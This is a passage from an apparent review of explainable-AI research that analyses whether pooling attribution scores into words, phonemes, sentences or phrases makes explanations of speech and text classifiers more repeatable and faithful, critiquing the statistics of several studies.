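The paper concludes in general terms that aggregation does not improve reliability, but it shows pooled results only for the CNN embedding, not for waveforms or spectrograms. The embedding is a reasonable choice for the main comparison because its frames are the input to the transformer. Waveform scores could behave differently, since each frame pools 320 samples of an oscillating signal.

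Spearman and Brown's formula for independent errors shows how far the result falls short of simple noise cancellation. With 20 frames per word and normally distributed scores, pooling should raise agreement as follows:

| Top-20% overlap for frames | Expected overlap after pooling |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | about 0.70 |
| 0.40 | about 0.80 |
| 0.50 | about 0.85 |

These figures are for long lists of words, and would be similar or slightly lower for the single top word out of five. The intent results stayed at or below 0.6, so errors that are independent from frame to frame can't be the main source of disagreement unless the frame scores agreed only slightly more than chance. That may well be true of LIME, whose raw scores were close to the baseline, but it seems less likely for Integrated Gradients.

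### Removing words instead of pooling them

For their other word-level test, Shen and colleagues adapted a method from *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features* (Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues, 2024). The method finds the start and end of each word with WhisperX, a transcription and alignment program. It then sets the waveform to zero for one word at a time and records how much the probability of the predicted label falls. This is feature ablation with words as units. A LIME version silences several words at once. Pastor and colleagues, like Shen and colleagues, leave out stretches without words, assuming that these carry no meaning and do not affect the prediction.

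Pastor and colleagues give the following scores for the command "Turn up the bedroom heat":

| Predicted label | turn | up | the | bedroom | heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action: increase | 0.250 | 0.545 | 0.260 | 0.139 | 0.021 |
| Object: heat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.550 |
| Location: bedroom | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.087 | 0.997 | 0.323 |

In each row, one word scores well above the rest. "Heat" leads the object row by 0.536, so a retrained copy would need to score the words very differently to put another one first. The location scores add up to 1.415, but a label's probability cannot exceed 1, so the scores are not shares of that probability. "The" ranks second for the action, so the scores do not reflect meaning alone. Silencing "the" may also disturb the sound of the neighbouring words.

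When Shen and colleagues applied LIME and ablation to whole words, agreement on the intent tasks was much higher than with pooled scores. There was no such improvement for gender and speaker, and they found no consistently reliable combination of method and input for those two tasks. Agreement also depended less on whether they altered the waveform, the spectrogram or the embedding. This makes sense, because replacing a whole word with silence should have nearly the same effect on the transformer in all three cases.

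Ablation gives the cleanest comparison because both sides use it, with the same models, recordings, words and measure. The only intended difference is whether the method silences small pieces and averages their effects or silences the whole word at once. Ablation involves no random sampling, so its advantage must come from what each procedure measures.

Some of LIME's improvement could be due to sampling. A two-second command contains 200 spans of 10 milliseconds, and an ordinary linear regression needs at least 200 altered inputs to estimate all the coefficients. The paper does not state how many LIME used. Five words have only 32 on/off patterns, so a modest number of draws covers most of them. LIME's low seed agreement on fine units may therefore be due largely to poor rerun agreement. Explaining the same copy twice with different random draws would measure this effect, but Shen and colleagues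 report no such test.

### Why location agreed less

Among the intent tasks, Location had lower agreement than Action and Object even when the units were whole words. Shen and colleagues suggest that the cues for Location may be more redundant, which would let different copies rely on different words.

Commands that mention no room are another possible cause. In Pastor and colleagues' analysis, the words that mattered most for the action include "language", "newspaper" and "pause", and a request to change the language or pause the music doesn't need a room. Silencing any one word of such a command may barely change the predicted location. Tiny differences would then decide which word ranks first, so two copies could easily disagree. Separate results for commands with and without a room would distinguish the two explanations.

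In a 2023 preprint of their study, Pastor and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked words drove the predictions. They silenced those words and measured how far the predicted probability fell, then kept only those words and measured the fall again. If an explanation is good, the probability should fall a lot in the first test and only a little in the second.

| Task | Top words silenced | Random words silenced | Only top words kept | Only random words kept |
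|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.619 | 0.294 | 0.158 | 0.474 |
| Object | 0.623 | 0.246 | 0.083 | 0.444 |
| Location | 0.465 | 0.195 | 0.065 | 0.339 |
| Emotion | 0.508 | 0.273 | 0.311 | 0.450 |

The first three rows are for Fluent Speech Commands and the last for IEMOCAP, a set of acted conversations labelled by emotion. Silencing words had less effect on location than on action or object, whether the words were top-ranked or random. For emotion, unlike the intent tasks, keeping only the top words still lowered the probability by 0.311, not much less than the 0.450 for random words. Much of the evidence for an emotion therefore seems to lie outside the top-ranked words, as one would also expect for gender and speaker identity.

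This is evidence of faithfulness, which Shen and colleagues did not measure. The test is biased toward the method, however, because both silence words. Pastor and colleagues also used one publicly available fine-tuned model per dataset, so their results don't show the effect of retraining.

### The top 20% of a short command

"Turn up the bedroom heat" has five words, so its top 20% is a single word. For commands of this length, ISA is simply the proportion of commands on which two copies choose the same top word. With other lengths the result depends on rounding, which the paper does not specify:

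| Words in command | 20% of the words | Chance level, rounded down | Chance level, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8 | undefined (no word selected) | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 1.2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The chance level is almost exactly 0.20 for frames and raw scores. At word level it could be higher or lower, depending on command lengths and the rounding rule. The shuffled baseline in the plots reflects both factors, but Shen and colleagues don't report its values in the text.

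How much pooling improves agreement after correction for chance depends on the level of chance overlap between words. An overlap of 0.50 between frames becomes 0.38 after correction. An overlap of 0.60 between words would become 0.53 if chance were 0.14, a moderate improvement, but only 0.40 if chance were 0.33, almost no improvement. Both increases are much smaller than the one independent errors would produce.

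Rounding can also limit agreement. Suppose a seven-word command has one decisive word and the measure selects two. Both copies choose the decisive word, but their second choices are arbitrary, so the expected overlap is only (1 + 1/6)/2 = 0.58. This limit can't be the main reason the pooled results stopped at 0.6, because whole-word removal scored much higher on the same commands.

Discarding pauses also complicates the comparison between frames and words. Suppose a recording has 100 frames, 60 of which contain speech, and two copies always place their top 20 frames in the speech but otherwise rank them at random. Their top frames overlap by 20/60 = 0.33 on average, well above the shuffled baseline of 0.20, only because neither selects frames from the pauses. Word-level scores exclude the pauses and so lose this source of agreement, which could hide a real improvement in agreement about words.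 To check, one could recompute the frame overlap on the speech frames alone and shuffle only those frames for the baseline.

These problems all apply to comparisons between levels. Comparing pooling with removing words is safer because both use the same words and so have the same chance level. The paper does not specify whether a pause counts as a separate unit when LIME and ablation work on whole words.

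### Why the errors did not cancel

Shen and colleagues think the underlying problem is that fine units are highly correlated and redundant, so the gradient or the effect of altering any one of them is very small and noisy. They argue that whole words leave little room for disagreement on intent, because the decision depends on particular words and silencing those words changes the output. For gender and speaker, the cues may run through the whole recording, and different copies of the model may use different cues.

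The explanation for whole words fits the results well, including the lack of improvement for gender and speaker, but the explanation for pooling is incomplete. Small effects alone do not lower a ranking measure, since dividing every score by 1,000 leaves the order unchanged. Noise does lower it, but averaging over 20 frames should remove most of the noise if it is independent from frame to frame.

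Something else must therefore limit the pooled scores. A training run may shift the scores of all the frames in a word up or down together, the copies may agree mainly about which parts of a word matter, or positive and negative scores may cancel. Even without noise, redundancy could hide a word's importance. Silencing 20 milliseconds of "kitchen" leaves the rest of the word audible, so every frame of a decisive word, and therefore their mean, may score near zero. The published agreement figures do not distinguish between these causes, but the frame scores used to calculate them could.

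### Phonemes and noisy recordings

In *Explainability for Speech Models*, Fucci, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) note that attribution methods for speech lag behind those for other kinds of data. A year later, Shen and colleagues wrote that the reliability of attribution methods on speech models remained largely unexplored. Studies that pool scores into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language such as /s/ and /f/, illustrate this gap because their explanations can look convincing without any test of repeatability.

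In *Phoneme Discretized Saliency Maps for Explainable Detection of AI-Generated Voice*, Gupta, Ravanelli and colleagues (2024) trained classifiers to separate real speech from the output of two speech synthesisers, Tacotron2 and FastSpeech2. They pooled the attribution scores within each phoneme and kept only the highest-ranked phonemes. They tested faithfulness by removing the selected phonemes from the recording and measuring how much the classifier's output dropped.

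With Integrated Gradients, pooling raised the drop from about 0.00001 to 0.10 for Tacotron2 and from about 0.001 to 0.35 for FastSpeech2. But removing random phonemes also produced drops of 0.037 and 0.27. Using the original scores only dims parts of the spectrogram slightly, whereas using the phoneme scores deletes whole stretches of sound. For FastSpeech2, most of the improvement therefore comes from deleting complete phonemes, and the remaining 0.08 comes from choosing the right ones. With the plain gradient, one of the six methods tested, the pooled scores did worse than random phonemes on Tacotron2 (0.015 compared with 0.037).

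The best pooling rule also differed between the synthesisers. Gupta and colleagues got the most faithful results from the mean of signed scores for Tacotron2 and from the sum of absolute scores for FastSpeech2. Shen and colleagues tested only one rule for pooling into words, and using absolute values or sums might have changed the agreement they found, although summing would have introduced agreement due to word length. The phoneme boundaries are also somewhat uncertain, because the recogniser that supplied them had a phoneme error rate of 24.6%.

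A larger study by Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026), *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, applied Grad-CAM to a detector of fake speech and averaged the scores within each phoneme. Grad-CAM weights the activations in a convolutional layer by the gradient of the chosen output. The study compared 16 methods of generating fakes on an evaluation set of 680,774 recordings. For the 25 phonemes (including silence) with the highest scores for fakeness, the scores differed significantly between generation methods. The effect was largest for the vowel in "go", where the generation method accounted for 13.5% of the variation in the scores.

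These are differences between groups of recordings within one trained detector. With so many recordings, individual errors average out and even small group differences become statistically significant, as Taylor and colleagues point out. The other 86.5% of the variation for that vowel has other sources, so the pattern may tell an analyst little about a single recording. Comparisons within one detector also can't show whether retraining it would change which phonemes stand out. Silence was among the units that differed strongly between types of fake, which suggests that discarding non-word stretches is not a safe default for every speech task.

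In *Listening with Attention*, Ranjan, Grover and colleagues (2026) kept the speech recogniser fixed, altered the recording slightly, for example with mild noise or a small time shift, and measured how similar the explanations remained. This is a form of repeatability, but not seed agreement. On the recogniser Whisper-large-v3, stability was 0.60 for LIME, 0.63 for Integrated Gradients, 0.65 for masking continuous stretches of audio, and 0.78 for their own method, which combines the model's attention weights across layers.

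Masking whole stretches was hardly more stable than Integrated Gradients. The gap of 0.02 is within the run-to-run variation, which Ranjan and colleagues estimate at 0.01 to 0.03. Whole words had a large advantage on the intent tasks, but the two results are compatible because the stretches were not specifically words and the task was transcription. Ranjan and colleagues also rescaled their stability values, so these can be used to rank methods within the study but can't be compared with ISA values.

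Scores could also be pooled by frequency. Shen and colleagues studied only units of time, but they suggest that frequency-based features may be more useful for some tasks. Gender and speaker identification are obvious candidates because the pitch and timbre of a voice persist across words. Pooling spectrogram scores into frequency bands would test whether averaging works better when the units match the cues. Removing each band from the recording would allow the same comparison that Shen and colleagues made for words.

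## Long texts: from tokens to sentences

In the speech experiments, averaging frame scores barely improved seed agreement, and removing whole words helped only when the task depended on particular words. Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison on written documents in *More Than Words*, with tokens as the fine units and sentences as the coarse ones. On two of their three datasets, summing token scores often raised seed agreement nearly as much as removing whole sentences did. Removing whole sentences also greatly improved rerun agreement, but summing token scores barely improved it.

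The study tested text classifiers that are small by current standards, and nobody appears to have repeated its agreement tests on newer language models. Both ways of scoring sentences are still in use. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) averages token scores over each pair of sentences and notes that perturbation methods can alter whole sentences directly.

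### Three datasets and four models

| Dataset | Task | Texts | Average words | Average sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | Is a film review positive or negative? | 50,000 | 232 | 10 |
| Medical | Which of five groups of conditions does an abstract concern? | 14,438 | 184 | 8 |
| Wiki | Is a Wikipedia article promotional or neutral in tone? | 41,460 | 2,603 | 117 |

Promotional articles tend to be shorter than neutral ones. Zafar and colleagues therefore removed every article under 500 words, so that the models could not predict the label from length.

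They trained four models on each dataset: BERT, RoBERTa, and their smaller versions, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa. Each has a pre-trained encoder, which turns tokens into vectors, and a newly added classifier, which averages the vectors and predicts a label. Training changed only the classifier and at most the last two layers of the encoder. For the seed test, they trained each model twice, with different random starting values in the classifier. The two copies therefore shared much from the start, like the speech models in Shen and colleagues' study.

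The two copies gave the same label to 96–98% of the test texts on IMDB and Wiki, with accuracies of 0.92 to 0.96. On Medical they matched on only 80–91% of texts, and accuracy was 0.60 to 0.65. Some disagreement between explanations on Medical may therefore reflect real differences between the models.

The team scored tokens with KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients on 1,000 random test texts per dataset. They summed the token scores in each sentence to get sentence scores. For KernelSHAP only, they also scored sentences by switching whole sentences on and off. They measured agreement as the Jaccard overlap between the top 25% of units from each explanation.

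### Agreement between retrained models

The table gives the median change in seed agreement from tokens to sentences, in percentage points. Each cell lists the values for BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa, in that order. A positive number means agreement was higher for sentences than for tokens.

| Dataset | SHAP, whole sentences | SHAP, summed | Integrated Gradients, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
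| IMDB | 20, 5, 14, 22 | 17, −3, 10, 17 | 16, −2, 13, 23 |
| Medical | 15, 11, 9, 17 | 14, −5, 9, 15 | 23, 3, 23, 21 |
| Wiki | −25, −19, −25, −4 | 5, −12, 5, −3 | −2, −9, −7, 0 |

Whole-sentence SHAP raised agreement for every model on IMDB and Medical, by 5 to 22 points, and lowered it for every model on Wiki, by 4 to 25 points. Summing SHAP scores raised agreement in 8 of the 12 cases. The number of gains for summed Integrated Gradients is also 8 in the paper's caption, but the table has 7 and one tie.

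Pooling worked better here than in the speech study. On IMDB and Medical, summing SHAP scores by sentence raised agreement by 9 to 17 points for every model except RoBERTa, within 5 points of the gain from removing whole sentences. For RoBERTa, summing lowered agreement by 3 and 5 points, while removing whole sentences raised it by 5 and 11.

These gains are less secure than they look because they are medians over texts, and when each explanation selects only two sentences, the overlap can only be 0, 1/3 or 1. With whole-sentence SHAP, two copies of BERT selected identical top sentences in 53% of the IMDB reviews, which is just enough to make the median overlap 1.

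The typical review may have gained 20 points while the mean over all reviews stayed almost the same. If the other 47% of reviews had an average sentence overlap of 1/3, the overall mean would be 0.53 + 0.47/3 = 0.69. *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper from much the same team, reports a mean token overlap of 0.68 for BERT on IMDB, apparently for the same models, since the accuracies match. The later paper uses medians because the sentence overlaps are very unevenly distributed, which is reasonable, but publishing the means as well would have settled the question.

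They do not explain the losses on Wiki. One possibility is that a promotional tone runs through a whole article, so two copies of the model can rely on different sentences and still reach the same label. That would resemble the speech results for gender and speaker identity. Another possibility, discussed below, involves the random draws in SHAP.

### Agreement between repeated runs

To measure rerun agreement, Zafar and colleagues ran KernelSHAP ten times on each text and took the median overlap over all pairs of runs. The changes from tokens to sentences, with the models in the same order as before, were:

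| Dataset | SHAP, whole sentences | SHAP, summed |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 62, 67, 65, 64 | −5, 0, −2, −3 |
| Medical | 65, 25, 63, 63 | −2, −1, 13, 13 |
| Wiki | 12, 35, 36, 36 | −17, −6, −11, 8 |

Agreement rose in all 12 cases with whole sentences, by 12 to 67 points. With summed scores, it fell in 8 cases, rose in 3 and stayed the same in 1. Both columns use the same sentences and the same measure, so the smaller number of units cannot explain the difference between them.

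The IMDB figures suggest that, in a typical review, two runs using summed scores each selected two sentences and had one in common, an overlap of 33%. If repeated runs of whole-sentence SHAP always selected the same top sentences (an overlap of 100%), the gains of 62 to 67 points imply token overlaps of 38%, 33%, 35% and 36% for the four models. Adding the changes for summed scores (−5, 0, −2 and −3) gives 33% in every case. This reconstruction is approximate because medians do not always add up this way, but the match across all four models supports it.

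#### Fewer subsets to sample

Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, suggest that reruns agree more at the sentence level because there are fewer possible subsets of sentences than of words. Their example uses Wikipedia passages that average 138 words and about five sentences. Switching individual words on and off gives about 10⁴¹ possible versions of such a passage, while switching whole sentences gives about 34.

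The arithmetic for Zafar and colleagues' texts supports this. They draw 2M + 2,048 random subsets, where M is the number of units. A review of 10 sentences gets 2,068 draws but has only 1,024 possible subsets, and an abstract of eight sentences gets 2,064 draws for 256 subsets. If the draws covered every subset, the Shapley values would be exact and all ten runs would agree perfectly.

In practice the coverage is incomplete, because Captum, the library the team used, draws subsets at random and can repeat them. In its current code, KernelSHAP first picks how many units to keep, favouring very small and very large numbers, and then picks which ones. This procedure would cover about 97% of the subsets of eight sentences with 2,064 draws, but only about 60% of the subsets of 10 sentences with 2,068 draws. The subsets missed in the 10-sentence case carry only about 15% of the weight in the exact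 calculation. The scores are therefore close enough to exact that the same sentences stay at the top unless two of them are nearly tied.

Many reviews have more than 10 sentences, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional sentence. But KernelSHAP fits a regression, so it can give stable scores without evaluating most of the subsets if it has many draws for each coefficient. It has about 207 draws per sentence for a review of 10 sentences, but only about nine per token if the same review has 300 tokens.

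Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, measured how much the number of draws affects token scores. They used Captum's KernelSHAP with five random seeds to explain the predictions of fine-tuned BERT models on 500 restaurant reviews from Yelp and 500 sentence pairs from MNLI. For MNLI, the model must label each pair as consistent, contradictory or unrelated.

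| Draws per text | Rank correlation between runs, Yelp | Rank correlation between runs, MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 200 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 2,000 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| 8,000 | 0.63 | 0.76 |

With 2,000 draws, close to Zafar and colleagues' setting, two runs on a Yelp review shared an average of only 4.4 of their top 10 tokens. Stability also fell as texts got longer. These results fit the low token overlaps that the IMDB figures imply, and they show that more computation can make runs agree more even if the unit stays the same.

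Using a different estimator can also help. Yang and colleagues got a correlation of 0.84 on Yelp with Captum's random-order Shapley sampler, but each explanation took 184 seconds, compared with 33 for KernelSHAP with 2,000 draws. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) found that reruns agreed perfectly for SHAP's Partition Explainer, which groups tokens with a deterministic algorithm, but not for LIME.

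#### Long articles and short inputs

Wiki articles average 117 sentences, but the models probably processed far fewer per article. BERT and related models accept at most 512 tokens at a time, and the team's earlier paper used that limit for IMDB. *More Than Words* gives no limit for Wiki, but an example article in its survey materials breaks off after about 390 words and 15 sentences, even though the dataset excludes articles under 500 words. A 512-token limit would cut an article off at about that length.

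Even 15 sentences have 32,768 subsets, so about 2,080 draws can cover only a small fraction of them. The scores on Wiki should therefore be less exact than those on IMDB and Medical. This matches the rerun gains, which are 12 to 36 points on Wiki and mostly 62 to 67 on the other two datasets.

RoBERTa's gain of only 25 points on Medical does not fit the pattern, because eight sentences should be easy to sample. A RoBERTa model with randomised upper layers gained 64 points on the same texts, so the number of sentences cannot be the obstacle. Several sentences may have had nearly equal scores in the trained model, so that even a small sampling error would change their order.

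#### Why summing did not cancel the sampling error

Pooling should work well against sampling error. For normally distributed scores, a Jaccard overlap of 0.35 between the top quarters of tokens corresponds to a correlation of about 0.57. Under the assumptions of the Spearman-Brown formula, summing the scores in a 23-token sentence would raise that correlation to 0.97. The summed scores should therefore have been almost as repeatable as scores computed for whole sentences.

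Pooling probably fails here because the signal in a review is concentrated in a few words. If the model relies mostly on "dull" in the sentence "The plot was dull from beginning to end", the sum adds one informative score to seven that are mostly sampling error. In the variance model, this corresponds to a large B (signal that varies within the sentence) and a small A (signal common to all its tokens). When A and C are both close to zero, the remaining signal and the error shrink at the same rate, so pooling leaves the correlation unchanged. The published figures fit this case, but confirming it would require the token scores.

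#### Tokens agreed more across models than across runs

Agreement should be lower between two separately trained models than between repeated runs on one model, because comparing two models adds differences. The two papers' results are therefore puzzling. The mean token overlap between two separately trained models was 68%, but the token overlap between repeated runs on one model was at most 38% in at least half of the reviews. This limit follows from the gain of 62 points for BERT on IMDB, since sentence overlap cannot exceed 100%.

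The team may have used the same random subsets for both models in the seed test. Two models that respond alike to the same altered texts would then have similar sampling errors, which would inflate their agreement. Alternatively, the team may have used fewer draws in the rerun test to save time, although the paper does not mention a different setting.

If the models did share their subsets, this inflated the agreement between token scores in the seed test, but it could not have done the same for sentence scores, which are nearly exact. The true gain from whole sentences on IMDB and Medical would then be larger than the table shows, and part of the loss on Wiki could come from the inflated token agreement. Repeating the seed test with fresh random subsets for each model would show how large this effect is.

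### Comparing with an untrained model

Explanations of two trained models could also agree for reasons unrelated to what the models learned, such as the position or length of a sentence. To check, Zafar and colleagues compared each trained model with a copy whose added layers they had reset to random values. They call this copy untrained, although it keeps the trained model's encoder and therefore much of what the encoder learned about language. Explanations that reflect the learned task should change when the added layers are randomized, so low overlap is better here.

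Some methods do badly on this test even for tokens. In their earlier paper, Zafar and colleagues found that the top tokens from the plain gradient overlapped by 68% between two trained models and by 69% between a trained and an untrained one, averaged over 16 model-dataset combinations. For SHAP, the overlaps were 65% and 29%.

Summing made this problem worse for Integrated Gradients, whose agreement with the untrained copy rose in 10 of 12 cases. For DistilBERT on Medical, agreement between trained copies rose by 23 points, but agreement with the untrained copy rose by 39. For RoBERTa on IMDB, agreement between trained copies fell by 2 points, while agreement with the untrained copy rose by 16. So some of the agreement between trained copies that Integrated Gradients gained from summing probably has nothing to do with the task.

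Sentence length is one possible source, since summing tends to give longer sentences higher scores whatever they contain. But SHAP scores were summed too, and their overlap with the untrained model fell in 10 of 12 cases, so length cannot be the full explanation. Averaging the token scores within each sentence would have tested the effect of length, but Zafar and colleagues report only sums.

The DistilBERT result on Medical may also rest on very few texts. In the earlier paper, the team compared explanations only for texts that both models labeled the same way. Trained and untrained DistilBERT agreed on 2% of the Medical texts. If the later study used the same rule, only about 20 of the 1,000 texts were left to compare.

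Whole-sentence SHAP appears to do well on this test, because its explanations of the trained and untrained models overlapped less than token-level explanations did in 10 of 12 cases. With BERT on IMDB, the two models had no top sentence in common in 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for tokens. Zafar and colleagues take this as evidence that sentence-level explanations are more robust.

Much of the difference on IMDB and Medical could arise because a text has fewer sentences than tokens. Two unrelated explanations that each select two of eight sentences share none 54% of the time, so 49% is no better than chance. Their median overlap is 0, compared with about 14% for the top quarter of a long list of tokens. Sentences would therefore look about 14 points better than tokens even if neither the sentence nor the token explanations were related to the untrained model's. The reported changes on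 IMDB for BERT, DistilBERT and DistilRoBERTa were −17, −16 and −11. In the earlier paper, the mean token overlap for SHAP between trained and untrained BERT on IMDB was 15%, already close to chance, which left little room for real improvement.

On Wiki, where the lists of sentences are longer, the decrease of up to 44 points is too large for this explanation. But whole-sentence agreement between trained models also fell on Wiki. For BERT, it fell by 25 points between trained copies and by 23 points between trained and untrained copies, so sentence scores separated the two comparisons no better than token scores did.

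### How much text must go before the prediction changes

Zafar and colleagues also measured infidelity. They deleted units, starting with the highest-scored, until the model's label changed, and recorded the percentage of tokens deleted. A low percentage means that the explanation gave its highest scores to text on which the prediction depended. The ranges below cover the four models.

| Scores | IMDB | Medical | Wiki |
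|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, tokens | 15–28% | 17–25% | 31–39% |
| Integrated Gradients, tokens | 39–47% | 18–26% | 38–46% |
| SHAP, whole sentences | 61–65% | 55–59% | 50–58% |
| SHAP, summed | 68–72% | 62–64% | 65–72% |
| Integrated Gradients, summed | 76–79% | 60–67% | 67–74% |

Sentences look much worse than tokens, but the measure puts long units at a disadvantage. Deleting "dull" removes one token, but deleting the sentence around it removes eight. Evidence in a review is also often redundant. If most sentences contain a negative word, deleting the evidence by token removes only those words, while deleting it by sentence removes most of the review. Zafar and colleagues give an example in which the important tokens are scattered across the text.

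The penalty is easy to underestimate. In the earlier paper, deleting tokens in random order changed the prediction on IMDB after 58–66% of the text was removed, about the same as deleting the top-ranked sentences in order. The sentence rankings may still be useful, because deleting random tokens leaves broken text, which may change a model's prediction sooner. A fair baseline would delete sentences in random order, but the study did not test this.

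Comparing sentence scores with each other avoids the problem of unit length. Whole-sentence SHAP had lower infidelity than summed SHAP for every model and dataset, by 4 to 17 points, which is moderate evidence that whole-sentence scores are more faithful. However, the test deletes whole sentences, as whole-sentence SHAP does, so it favours those scores just as the silencing test favoured whole-word scores in speech.

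Rychener and colleagues tested faithfulness differently. They gave models a question and a passage, and asked whether the passage answered the question. The sentence containing the answer served as the correct explanation. Their method, GUTEK, removes one or a few sentences at a time and fits a linear regression to the model's output. They compared it with LIME word scores summed within each sentence.

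With 10 altered texts per passage, the overlap between the selected and the correct sentence was 89% for GUTEK and 38% for summed LIME. With 100 altered texts, LIME's overlap rose to 58%. Part of the gap therefore arises because 10 altered texts are too few for LIME to score so many words, in line with the explanation for the rerun gains. The methods also choose different alterations, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the unit.

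Rychener and colleagues think unnatural inputs are another part of the problem. Removing random words produces ungrammatical sentences unlike the training data, while removing a full sentence usually leaves normal prose. They deleted the same number of words each way from 10,000 Wikipedia passages and measured how far BERT's internal representations moved from the originals. The distance was 8.6 for random words and 4.1 for full sentences.

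They suggest that this also explains the higher seed agreement in Zafar and colleagues' study. Two models may treat normal text alike but respond differently to broken text, so explanations that depend on broken text would differ more. This could account for RoBERTa, which gained agreement on IMDB and Medical only with whole sentences. It is less convincing for the other three models, because their summed SHAP scores, which came from texts with random tokens missing, gained almost as much.

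### Whether highlighted sentences help readers

Zafar and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. Crowdworkers labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or Wikipedia excerpts as promotional or neutral. They saw the text plain, with highlighted tokens, or with highlighted sentences. The highlights came from BERT and covered 10% of the text in both cases, so the team cut off any sentence that would have exceeded the limit.

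| Condition | Accuracy, IMDB | Total time, IMDB | Accuracy, Wiki | Total time, Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.87 | 2,111 s | 0.62 | 2,292 s |
| Tokens | 0.80 | 2,084 s | 0.61 | 3,134 s |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 2,104 s | 0.65 | 2,047 s |

Sentence explanations did better than token explanations on both datasets, but plain text gave the highest accuracy on IMDB. Accuracy differed significantly across the three IMDB conditions (p = 0.001). The difference between tokens and sentences was not significant, because its p-value of 0.03 was above the 0.017 threshold the team had set to correct for multiple comparisons. On Wiki, neither the overall difference (p = 0.19) nor the difference between tokens and sentences (p = 0.10) was significant. The paper nevertheless describes sentence explanations as significantly more effective.

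The evidence is weaker still because the tests treated the 2,150 IMDB labels and 1,950 Wiki labels as independent, even though each participant labelled 50 texts. Only 43 people took part for IMDB and 39 for Wiki, or 12 to 15 per condition, so a few careless or unusually skilled participants could shift the results. The largest difference was in completion time on Wiki, where people with highlighted sentences finished about 18 minutes sooner than people with highlighted tokens. But individual times varied widely, and a t-test on the published means and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.07.

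## Short texts: from tokens to phrases

Zafar and colleagues went straight from tokens to whole sentences. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) tested whether a much smaller step, from tokens to phrases such as "the black dog", is enough to make different attribution methods agree. Average agreement rose from 0.61 for tokens to 0.69 for phrases. But agreement between shuffled scores rose by about as much, so most of the gain probably comes from chance. The study also only checks whether two methods point to the same phrase, without adding or averaging scores.

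### One model, six methods

The task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kamp and colleagues used e-SNLI, a dataset in which annotators also highlighted the words that explain the correct label, about four per sentence pair. They trained DistilBERT ten times with different seeds and kept the copy whose attribution scores differed least from those of the other nine. All the results come from that copy, on just over 9,800 test pairs, so they concern agreement between attribution methods, not between seeds.

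The six methods were LIME, Partition SHAP (a version of SHAP that groups tokens), the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and a variant of each gradient method that multiplies the result by the token's embedding, the model's vector for that token. The standard formula for Integrated Gradients already includes a similar multiplication, so it is closer to Integrated Gradients × Input than to the version without the multiplication.

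The team identified phrases with a shallow parser, a program that cuts a sentence into non-overlapping phrases without building a full grammatical tree. It grouped an average of 24.4 tokens into 15.3 phrases, or only 1.6 tokens per phrase. Many phrases are single tokens, including every punctuation mark. Averaging scores over such short units could not have raised agreement much. With independent errors, correlation would rise from 0.20 to only about 0.29 under the Spearman-Brown formula.

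### A phrase counts if any of its tokens does

Kamp and colleagues first select the top tokens for each method, then count a phrase as selected if it contains at least one of them. Suppose one method selects "dog" and "chased" in "the dog chased a ball", and another selects "the" and "chased". They share one of the three tokens that either method selects, but both select the phrases "the dog" and "chased", so they agree perfectly on phrases.

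When the number of selected tokens is fixed, this rule is a form of pooling by maximum, because it selects a phrase whenever the phrase's highest-scoring token is selected. Taking the maximum doesn't cancel random errors, so agreement can rise only because two methods that choose different words in the same phrase now count as agreeing on it. The rule also favours long phrases, since a three-token phrase has three chances to contain a selected token.

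Kamp and colleagues chose this rule because they question whether any way of aggregating scores is sensible when one method systematically gives more credit to a noun's modifier and another to the noun itself. Their own main example weakens this argument. If one method scores "the dog" as 8 and 1 and another as 1 and 8, the average is 4.5 for both, so averaging removes the difference as well as selection does. Averaging would be a problem if a method gave high scores to function words everywhere, because it would then favour the phrases that contain the most of them. The study did not compare the two approaches, so its results provide little evidence about summed or averaged scores.

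### Different methods prefer different words

The team compared the kinds of tokens in each method's top four. Partition SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient selected a mix close to that of the human annotators. The other three methods selected more stop words (common words such as "the" and "is") and more punctuation. About 40% of the tokens Integrated Gradients selected were stop words, and about 10% were punctuation.

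Nearly every test pair has a full stop after each sentence, whatever the label, so the model is unlikely to use full stops as evidence. Kamp and colleagues suggest that some methods may find the right part of the sentence but not the right word. If so, comparing phrases should help. However, they treat each punctuation mark as a separate phrase, so a full stop next to an important phrase still counts as a miss.

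Chi-square tests found significant differences in 25 of 36 comparisons between the two sets of methods, counting the annotators in the first set, and no significant differences within either set. The test statistics are all below 21, far too small for clear differences between samples of more than 39,000 selected tokens per method. The team probably entered percentages as if they were counts out of 100. If so, the differences between the sets are more certain than the tests suggest, but there may also be real differences within each set.

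The clearest example of the methods selecting different words comes from 1,963 two-word phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient selected the noun in 1,951 of them, and Gradient × Input selected the determiner in 899 (46%) of those 1,951. Gradient × Input selected an average of 1.2 words per phrase, so it must have selected both words in about a fifth of the phrases. It selected the determiner alone in between a quarter and just under half of the phrases, depending on whether the 899 include those where it selected both words.

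The two methods really do disagree about tokens, and the disagreements disappear at the phrase level. But the team included only phrases that Partition SHAP, LIME and both of these methods had selected. This guaranteed agreement about phrases, so the example shows how pooling can remove disagreement but not how often it does.

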